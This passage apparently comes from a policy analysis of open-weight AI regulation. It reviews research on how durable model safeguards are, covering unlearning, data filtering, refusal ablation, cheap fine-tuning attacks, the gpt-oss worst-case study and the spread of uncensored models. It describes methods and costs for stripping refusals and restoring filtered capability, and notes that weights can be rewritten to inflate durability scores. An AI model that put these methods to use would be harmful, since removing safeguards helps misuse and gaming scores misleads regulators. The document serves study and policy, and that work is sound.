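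Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that would remove one chosen skill, survive later modification and leave neighbouring skills intact. They tested methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as geography, invented film directors and the programming language Perl. None met all three requirements.

The Perl results show how hard it is to remove a skill lastingly without harming others. A narrow edit produced five models that had lost much of their ability to write working Perl, with no serious damage elsewhere. All five regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. In eight of ten runs with broader edits, the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, suffered too much before its Perl skill had dropped to the target.

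*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. It compares six methods on how well they remove the target knowledge, resist its recovery and preserve the model's usefulness, and no method does well on all three. RMU, a widely used method, preserved 99.2% of the model's usefulness but did not effectively remove the knowledge.

### Why evaluations overstate durability

Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best survive only several hundred steps, according to the review by Casper and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues also consider these safeguards hard to evaluate reliably. The gap between developers' results and other researchers' results has several causes, most of which would also affect an official test.

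Sometimes the original test of a defence was too narrow. Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Qi and co-authors re-examined two prominent defences, TAR and RepNoise. Changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. A random seed only sets details such as the order in which a model sees its examples, so an attacker could get past the defence by luck.

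A defence may also resist only the attack its developers had in mind. Proud and Fram trained three models to withstand one known method of removing refusals, and the models still refused at least 88.8% of the time when attacked with that method. After eight steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest amount tested, the same models refused no more than 20% of the time.

Testers who ask only direct questions can also wrongly conclude that a model lacks knowledge when it is only refusing to answer. In another experiment, Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions and to give wrong answers if someone removed the refusals. Both refused all 159 test questions. But when the models had to judge a list of candidate answers that included the right one, they picked it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the original model. An attacker would have gained little here, because the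 much weaker model that supplied the candidates did about as well by itself.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used a stricter test, comparing the internal workings of unlearned models with those of models retrained from scratch without the data that unlearning was supposed to remove. Many unlearned models passed the usual tests of their outputs but still differed internally from the retrained models by more than chance would explain. In many cases, the difference left a risk that further training would bring the information back.

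A model's tamper-resistance score can depend on how the developer has written the weights down, which is the most awkward finding for a regulator. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two versions of a model, one of which was filtered, meaning it had never seen certain hazardous biology material. After equal amounts of retraining on biology questions, the filtered version reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered version 68.9%, so the filtered one looked more resistant. But when the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights instead made that model slower to retrain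 than the filtered one.

The rewriting took few resources and no extra training. A developer could therefore use it to improve a model's durability score without making the model any safer, and an attacker could undo the apparent gain. The experiment shows that a single retraining run is weak evidence of durability. It does not prove that filtering is useless, because it covers only one pair of models and one training budget.

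Rosati and colleagues also set out what a guarantee would require. Let τ(M, A) be the number of training steps that attack A needs to bring model M to a given level of harmful performance. A promise that M will hold for at least B steps is true only if

B ≤ τ(M, A) for every attack A that the promise covers.

Testers can measure τ only for the attacks they try. Each measured value is an upper limit on B, and a better attack may lower that limit. So a developer can disprove a claim of durability by experiment, but can't prove it by showing that the safeguards survived a set of attacks.

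### A test that nearly every model fails

Suppose a government copied condition (b) of the Cryptography Note and released a model's weights only if users could not easily change its safeguards. TamperBench's results suggest that Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B would both fail, although Qwen3-0.6B has less than a hundredth as many weights and is unlikely to be much help to anyone planning an attack. StrongREJECT rates how compliant and convincing an answer is, not whether someone could use it to cause serious harm. Officials therefore could not tell from these failures which model to worry about.

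If officials applied such a rule strictly, it would amount to a general ban on open weights, including thousands of harmless models. To avoid that, they would have to grant waivers to almost everyone or read "easily" so loosely that everything passed, and the rule would have little practical effect. Condition (b) avoided this problem because some ordinary products, such as a games console with locked encryption, could meet it, while others, such as editable source code, could not.

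The formula for the modifiability test given earlier is a little better at separating weak models from strong ones, since a model too weak to do the harmful tasks shows no rise in its score and passes. But it can separate them only because it already contains a capability test.

Basing controls on whether safeguards can be removed also has a perverse result for models that hardly refuse in the first place. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes. In that evaluation, Kimi K3 did better on offensive cyber tasks than earlier open-weight models but worse than the leading American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that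 the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive operations.

On cyber tasks, Kimi K3 therefore resembles the invented model Q. It could pass a test that measures only the rise after retraining, while an equally capable model that refused until someone retrained it could fail. The government could fix this by also requiring models to have safeguards, but then Kimi K3 would fail on cyber tasks, as would nearly every other model.

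### How durable would be durable enough?

A test that few products pass today can still be useful if it gives developers a reason to improve, and there has been some progress. Hossain and colleagues tried a much weaker attack on Qwen3-8B and found that a tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two versions of an unlearning method at the point where both have forgotten equally well. On both datasets tested, the version with an added component recovers less of the forgotten knowledge when retrained. A graded score could register gains like these even if no model got the top score.

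Small gains also have some practical value. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. A modest obstacle may therefore stop casual misuse, at least until someone shares a copy with the safeguards removed.

If a durability score decided whether a company could release a model, the company would have an incentive to game it. Casper and colleagues worry that weak evaluations encourage superficial safeguards. The most resistant models in these experiments were also noticeably less capable, so a durability score by itself could reward a developer for releasing a worse model. Any such test would have to measure capability as well as resistance, continue the attack well past the length the developer had prepared for, and run the same attack on an undefended model for comparison.

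It would also need a pass mark, and the cost of computing suggests how high that should be. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suppose that 5,000 steps cost $50, or one cent per step. An attack of several hundred steps, which the best defences can survive, would then cost a few dollars, and an attack of 10,000 steps would cost only $100. An attacker with $10,000, the value of b* in the earlier example, could pay for a million steps. Larger models cost more per step, and the attacker also needs suitable training data, which may or may not be a serious obstacle.

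Officials could learn little about serious misuse from the result unless some useful models withstood attacks beyond b* that their developers did not choose. There would be little point in requiring safeguards to withstand more than it would take to get the same capability some other way. No defence in these studies has been shown to come near b*.

An attacker with budget b* could not get past the refusals of a model that did reach that level, so the model would satisfy h(M, b*) < T and pass the capability test too. A developer who built durable safeguards would therefore get credit for them under a capability test, without a separate rule on modifiability.

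## Does fine-tuning expose capability a model already has, or add new capability?

Cheap fine-tuning of an ordinary open model mostly exposes capability the model already has. It can add much more capability to a model whose developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because that model hasn't yet learned the material. A tester who only removes refusals will therefore get a fair estimate of what a malicious user could do with an ordinary model, but may badly underestimate what they could do with a filtered one.

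*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a strong version of the claim that fine-tuning only exposes capability a model already has. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds a thin "wrapper", so further training can quickly revive whatever the wrapper hides. If that were always true, anything a retrained model could do would already have been in the weights the developer released. The claim is much less true of the models that O'Brien and colleagues built.

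### An example with invented scores

Removing a model's refusals exposes capability it already has, while training it on specialist material or connecting it to tools such as a web browser can add new capability. The table uses invented scores out of 100 on a set of harmful tasks. The filtered model's developer removed hazardous material from the data before pre-training.

| Model | As released | Refusals removed | After specialist training | Exposed | Added |
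|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 55 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| Filtered | 10 | 12 | 40 | 2 | 28 |

Both models score 10 as released, so testing the released versions would not distinguish them. The ordinary model scores low because it refuses to answer. The filtered model also refuses, but it would score low anyway because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

Suppose a rule restricts models that score 50 or more on a capability test. The ordinary model passes 50 as soon as someone removes its refusals, while the filtered model stays below 50 even after specialist training. If the threshold were 30, the rule should restrict both models, because specialist training raises the filtered model to at least 30. But officials who stopped testing after removing the refusals would measure the filtered model at 12 and leave it unrestricted.

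Real experiments don't separate the two effects this neatly. Practice questions may improve a model's use of facts it already had, and the table would count that improvement as added capability. Poorly done fine-tuning can also damage a model, so that its score understates the knowledge it had before.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the "safety gap", which is the difference in a model's dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards and does nothing else. They knew of no set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. So they estimated dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy by its compliance rate.

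They measured accuracy with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions relate to weapons and attacks but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests with the help of another AI model and counted how many the tested model answered. A model that refuses every request scores zero on this measure, however much it knows.

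The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. To remove safeguards, they fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They also used refusal ablation, which needs no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal signals that goes with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can't produce it. These are the biology results after fine-tuning on the 51 requests, with gaps calculated from the team's rounded figures.

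| Llama 3 model | Accuracy before and after | Compliance before and after | Capability score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning greatly increased compliance but hardly changed accuracy, which is good evidence that these safeguards had only been hiding knowledge the models already had. But 51 examples are too few to teach a model much biology, so the result is not evidence that fine-tuning can never add knowledge.

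Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The overall trend supports this, though the 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one. The 70-billion model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests when Meta released it, so removing its safeguards made less difference. In the Qwen family, the gap rose from −0.15 for the smallest model to 0.62 for the 32-billion one and 0.60 for the 72-billion one. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests as released, and fine-tuning made it less compliant and less accurate. Part of the growth in that family therefore comes from larger models being better at refusing before fine-tuning.

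The safety gap is close to what a modifiability test measures, and the score after safeguards are removed is close to what a capability test measures. The two rank some models differently. The 8-billion-parameter Llama looks worse than the 70-billion-parameter one by the safety gap, although the larger model is clearly more capable once safeguards are removed. The score after removal is a better guide to what someone could do with a model.

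The scores are rough. Multiplying the two rates assumes that models know as much about openly dangerous questions as about harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. Multiple-choice accuracy also overstates what weak models know. A model that guesses among four options gets 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, so the smallest Llama's 57% is weak evidence that it knows much about the subject.

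Fine-tuning also typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged, so it probably shows the models' original capability more accurately.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, more dangerous. It assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the model with the company's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well on tasks.

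One kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It brought the refusal rate close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests. The other kind was also meant to raise the model's ability in biology or cybersecurity, with a separate version for each.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while working on a problem. They trained it on public datasets, data built with outside experts, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, where early tests had shown it was weakest compared with human experts. They then ran four tests comparing the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

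| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three | Above the experts' 20% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers, at 80% |
| Mistakes in published lab instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert, at 42% |
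| Mistakes in unpublished lab instructions | Worse | Significantly better | Below a strong expert, at 36.4% |

Most of the comparisons with experts come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version of the model, while the other results are for a nearly finished version. In the model card, o3 also comes first on the test of practical knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek R1 that could also browse the web.

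The written answers are the clearest evidence that fine-tuning exposed capability the model already had. The released model scored zero on them because it refused to answer, and the retrained model beat the human experts. OpenAI attributes the improvement in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. It also says that most of the gain came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so the specialist biology training seems to have added less than the browser did.

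In cybersecurity, the released model never refused OpenAI's tests, so there was no capability hidden behind refusals for fine-tuning to expose. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They then tested it on harder challenges written for professionals and on five simulated computer networks that it had to attack from start to finish.

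The training added very little to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the improvement was within the margin of error, and it finished 3 points behind o3. No model got through any of the simulated networks without help. Web browsing helped the retrained model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. OpenAI was not surprised, because gpt-oss already had extensive training in carrying out long tasks.

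The researchers also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps. None of these methods gained more than four points. OpenAI estimated that repeated attempts would help more, with the model solving 75% of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own machine when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

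### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that even the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" level in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI used o3 as a reference point because it had judged that model to be below the level too.

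OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The company concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and it says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

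OpenAI had an interest in this result. Three outside reviewers (the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. It did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. That flaw makes gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was, which is evidence against OpenAI having biased the conclusion in its own favor.

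A more serious gap is that the study did not test training gpt-oss on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. It acknowledges that restoring the filtered documents might have raised the model's ability more than reinforcement learning did. The study therefore shows that expensive reinforcement learning added little to gpt-oss, but not how much an attacker could add with the missing documents.

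Filtering gpt-oss's training data may not have reduced its biology capability much. To test this, OpenAI trained its closed model o4-mini not to refuse requests, as it had done with gpt-oss. The two models had similar general ability, but o4-mini had been trained on the full biology datasets. If reducing those datasets had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology, but it did not.

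### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues had better results with a stricter filter. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They used all the data for some models, and for the others they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small AI model to check the suspicious documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

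The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge and common sense. On the hardest version of the biology test, in which a model has to judge each answer without comparing it to the others, they did no better than chance. The team tested only knowledge that stands in for dangerous expertise, and none of the models was strong. They trained the unfiltered one only until it got half of the standard WMDP biology questions right.

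O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned them on 24,453 scientific documents about the removed subjects, making two passes through the set, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pre-training.

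Another experiment more clearly distinguishes exposing capability from adding it. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text that was not aimed at the missing biology. Models that had learned the biology and then been trained to suppress it quickly recovered it, while the filtered models did not improve at all. Unrelated training can therefore expose only knowledge that a model has already learned.

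That durability is still cheap to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the 10,000-step run as enough to recover the lost performance and price it at about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resisting fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, but agree that a longer run would cost little more.

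O'Brien and colleagues expect training data to be the bigger obstacle. They suggest that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars (the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make). That would be too expensive for the attacker with $10,000 in the earlier example, but once someone has collected the material, they can give it to others.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Casper and colleagues think filtering is more durable when it removes a whole scientific field rather than a niche topic. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because defence requires the same knowledge. They also suggest that the poor result for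 gpt-oss may have come from how OpenAI filtered, although developers publish too little about their filters to allow a precise comparison.

### Supplying the material at run time

A person can also supply the missing information in the prompt without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtering lowered the models' scores when they had to answer from memory, but the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

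Filtering training data removes facts but leaves the model able to read, so it can still understand a passage, connect it to a question and state the answer. A developer could prevent that only by making the model worse at reading scientific text in general, or by training it to fail on certain subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects so that it cannot use information about them even when that information is in the prompt. Filtered models with this training resisted questions that came with an abstract, but no defence worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

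How much this weakness matters depends on what the model does with the material. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they show that the model could find an answer in a paragraph, not that it could plan anything. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the information could read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about isolated facts, but it is less reassuring about a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine them. The browsing tool was one of the main reasons that gpt-oss improved in biology.

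Under a capability test, a model that was trained on filtered data but can search the web should therefore count as lacking only the knowledge that a search cannot supply.

### Retraining models of genomes and proteins

Developers of specialised biology models have used filtering training data as their main safeguard. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of human language, and their developers usually publish the weights. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants.

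That exclusion let other researchers test whether fine-tuning can add capability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) trains the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on viral sequences of the excluded kind and compares its abilities before and after. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues (2025) also retrained Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes and improved some capabilities that could be misused. Here fine-tuning added capability. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much the exclusion reduced the model's abilities or whether retraining made up the full difference.

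Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data lowered performance on viruses and left other performance largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger.

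Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The costs below are for the computing needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at modelling viral proteins. The costs for the two smaller models use the conversion rate that Maiwald and colleagues applied to the largest.

| Size of protein model | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million weights | About $1 |
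| 650 million weights | About $14 |
| 3 billion weights | $47 to $79 |

Even the largest model needed no more than 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 315 billion in pre-training. The filtered model had already learned how proteins work in general, so it only had to learn what was particular to viruses. Adding a capability can therefore take nearly as little effort as exposing one when the model already has most of the underlying knowledge and the missing data is easy to find. Protein data is usually easy to find because most of what is relevant is public.

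A filtered model also regained some of its lost performance when the researchers trained it on data their filter had allowed, but it still performed worse than an unfiltered model given the same training. The tests measured how well the models handled viral proteins in general, not whether they could help anyone cause harm.

Because the cost rises with model size, filtering might protect much larger models. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, still within the $10,000 budget of the earlier example. This is a crude extrapolation from small protein models, and the cost rose faster than size between 150 and 650 million weights.

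There is also some evidence from language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered models needed roughly 7,000 times as much computing to become as good at medicine as unfiltered ones. That figure applies to ordinary training on the filtered data, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model on medical text would need far less computing.

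### Where the claim holds

Fine-tuning mostly exposes existing capability in a general-purpose model that learned from largely unfiltered data and then received refusal training. Officials can remove such a model's refusals and measure the capability that remains. Expensive specialist training may add a little, as it did with gpt-oss, but gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use. A model without that training might gain more, but these studies did not test one.

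The claim that fine-tuning only exposes existing capability fails for models whose developers thoroughly filtered the training data, including the small language models in *Deep Ignorance* and the protein models. It probably fails for Evo 2 too, and it fails to a lesser degree for any model that becomes more capable with a search tool or a folder of documents. None of these studies measured the important case of a large general-purpose model trained on effectively filtered data, then retrained by someone who has the missing material.

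A modifiability test would treat added and exposed capability the same. Undoing the filtering in any of the protein models costs less than $80 in computing, so the test would show a large, cheap change, as it would for an ordinary model that loses its refusals. A capability test doesn't need to distinguish them, but it is accurate for a filtered model only if the testers train the model on the material that was filtered out.

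Whether fine-tuning exposes capability or adds it matters for what else a government might do. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the data that someone would need to retrain a filtered model. That could keep the capability difficult to add, but it would do nothing about an unfiltered model, which was trained on the data before release.

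## Why treat open weights differently from a hosted model with the same capability?

A dangerous model is harder to control once people can download it, even if it is no more capable than a hosted one. A host can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw its model, but a developer who has published the weights cannot. This is a good reason to restrict open release at a lower level of capability than hosted release, but not to make the restriction depend on how easily safeguards can be removed, because developers give up these powers over every open model, including any whose refusals prove hard to remove.

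### The same weights, released in two ways

Suppose two companies own identical models. One runs its model as a hosted service, and the other publishes the weights. Any test of the weights alone would give both models the same score, so if capability were the only hazard, a rule would have to restrict both or neither.

The hosted model would probably cause less harm, though. Anyone misusing it has to get past the host's filters, and every attempt gives the host a chance to notice a flaw in them and fix it for all users at once.

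Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a month try to misuse each model for two years. All 2,400 succeed with the open model, because somebody has posted a version without refusals. On the hosted model, a jailbreak works for half of those who try. If the host fixes the flaw after a month and nobody finds another, 50 people succeed, and the open model has led to 48 times as much misuse. If attackers always find a new jailbreak immediately, 1,200 succeed, and the open model has led to only twice as much. The case for treating the two differently therefore depends heavily on how well hosts respond to misuse.

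In at least one area, people who want to do harm already favour open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How Concordia AI and Z.AI would set the threshold

In their framework, Tse and colleagues turn this difference into a procedure for deciding on a release. They judge the risk along four dimensions:

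- Deployment environment: where and how people run the model, and what oversight exists there. An open model can end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project without its developer knowing.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, flaws in the model and mistakes by the people who deploy it.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For an open model, this means what a well-resourced actor could get out of it by fine-tuning.
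- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because DNA suppliers check their orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the release as a whole rather than setting a pass mark for each dimension.

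To assess the threat source, they distinguish four kinds of actor.

| Actor | What they can do with an open model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run it with existing software and try published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune it fully and build it into larger systems that carry out tasks |
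| Well-resourced actors | Apply expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's |

A host can exclude some of these people, while an open release reaches all of them. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower as-released capability than a hosted model, but they do not say how much lower.

A lower threshold for open models needs to apply to the score after modification, as the framework's enabling-capability dimension already calls for. The ordinary model in the earlier example scored 10 as released and 55 once someone had removed its refusals. If the threshold were 50 for hosted models and 30 for open ones, that model would pass both on its as-released score, although anyone who downloaded it could soon have a version that scored 55.

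The assessment puts each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that people have stripped of refusals or retrained to do harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up of reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take further measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example through a hosted service or access for vetted researchers |
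| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in an area such as biological or cyber weapons | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

The difference between open and hosted release matters most in the yellow zone, because the controls that would make the risk tolerable there, such as identity checks and filters, can't be enforced once the weights are published. A company might therefore reasonably sell access to a yellow-zone model without publishing it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to deal with the consequences.

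Z.AI publishes weights itself, and released GLM-5.3 in stages, so the lower threshold it recommends would apply to its own models. The framework leaves out loss of control, meaning AI systems escaping human direction, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They base their case for a lower threshold on misuse and accidents.

### One person's work can serve many

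Tse and colleagues think how these actors interact matters more than any one of them alone, because ordinary users can run a version whose safeguards a professional team has removed.

People already remove safeguards from open-weight models on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, surveys the hosting site Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original "uncensored" models, which were deliberately modified to remove refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so can run on an ordinary computer.

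The people who remove safeguards from models are mostly not the people who compress them. Three large redistributors made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them takes requests from the public. A different account removed the safeguards from 192 models, and other people made about 1,800 copies of the results, so removing an original does not end the supply. Hugging Face no longer carries the models of one of the three redistributors. 10a Labs says that copies are still in circulation but does not say how many.

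Stripping a model of its safeguards has also become easier. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, reduced the work to a single command. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new programs began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared, when another service was making uncensored models easier to install. This suggests that easier installation did more to spread the use of uncensored models than the number of such models did.

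These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results, no human checked its accuracy, and some of the web pages counted may hold the same weights. The figures measure supply and interest, and are only weak evidence of how much harm anyone has done.

Even so, redistribution undermines the modifiability test, which measures what one person gains by spending a small budget. If removing a model's safeguards costs $200 and 1,000 people download the result, that is 20 cents each. Once someone with budget b has posted a modified copy, everyone else can get h(M, b) for free. How capable the model becomes in the hands of the most skilled person willing to share it therefore matters far more than whether a typical user could have made the change.

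The largest open models need expensive hardware to run, even when someone else has already modified and shared them. For that reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards the models complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who checked only whether the model still worked might not have noticed the change.

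Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning did similar damage to a model's safety training whether the examples conflicted with that training strongly, conflicted with it weakly, or were chosen at random. This suggests that the damage doesn't depend on a few unusual examples. Inside a fine-tuned model, they found that a signal for refusing still appeared but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. This explains why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and adding a fixed prefix worded like a refusal could halve the rate of harmful answers.

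The effect varies widely among published medical models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical questions. One medical model from the same family, UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another to 4.8%. The models' makers trained them differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

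*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) even reports that UltraMedical's training consistently improved safety, while three other families of medical models became less safe. The two studies used different tests and may have used different versions of UltraMedical. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests two medical models against the models their makers started from. The safety score fell by about a fifth in the 8-billion-weight model and by about a quarter in the 32-billion-weight model.

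Ease of modification is most directly a problem when safeguards are lost by accident. A clinic or software company might fine-tune a model and deploy it believing that it still refuses what the original refused. But restricting publication of the weights would be a crude remedy, partly because customers of hosted fine-tuning services can make the same mistake. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the loss, since it occurs in their version, not the developer's. A duty to retest refusals after fine-tuning would address the problem more directly than restricting publication.

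### Hosts fail too

Hosts often can't stop misuse, though the case for treating hosted models more leniently assumes they can. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Anthropic has said that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks (Fortune, 2026).

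Thieves could also copy a closed model's weights from its developer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that a stolen model would pose much the same risks as an open one. They add that closed models are more capable on average.

A host may not want to prevent the behaviour that worries a regulator. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai sells online access to uncensored models and commissioned one from a developer known for making them. Such a company could monitor its customers and cut them off, but it is selling models that don't refuse requests. Hosting a model lets a company control its use but doesn't ensure that it will, so a rule that favours hosted models should require hosts to show which controls they use.

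These failures narrow the difference between hosted and open models but do not eliminate it. In the hypothetical calculation, the hosted model caused less harm even when attackers always had a working jailbreak.

### Weak models and defenders

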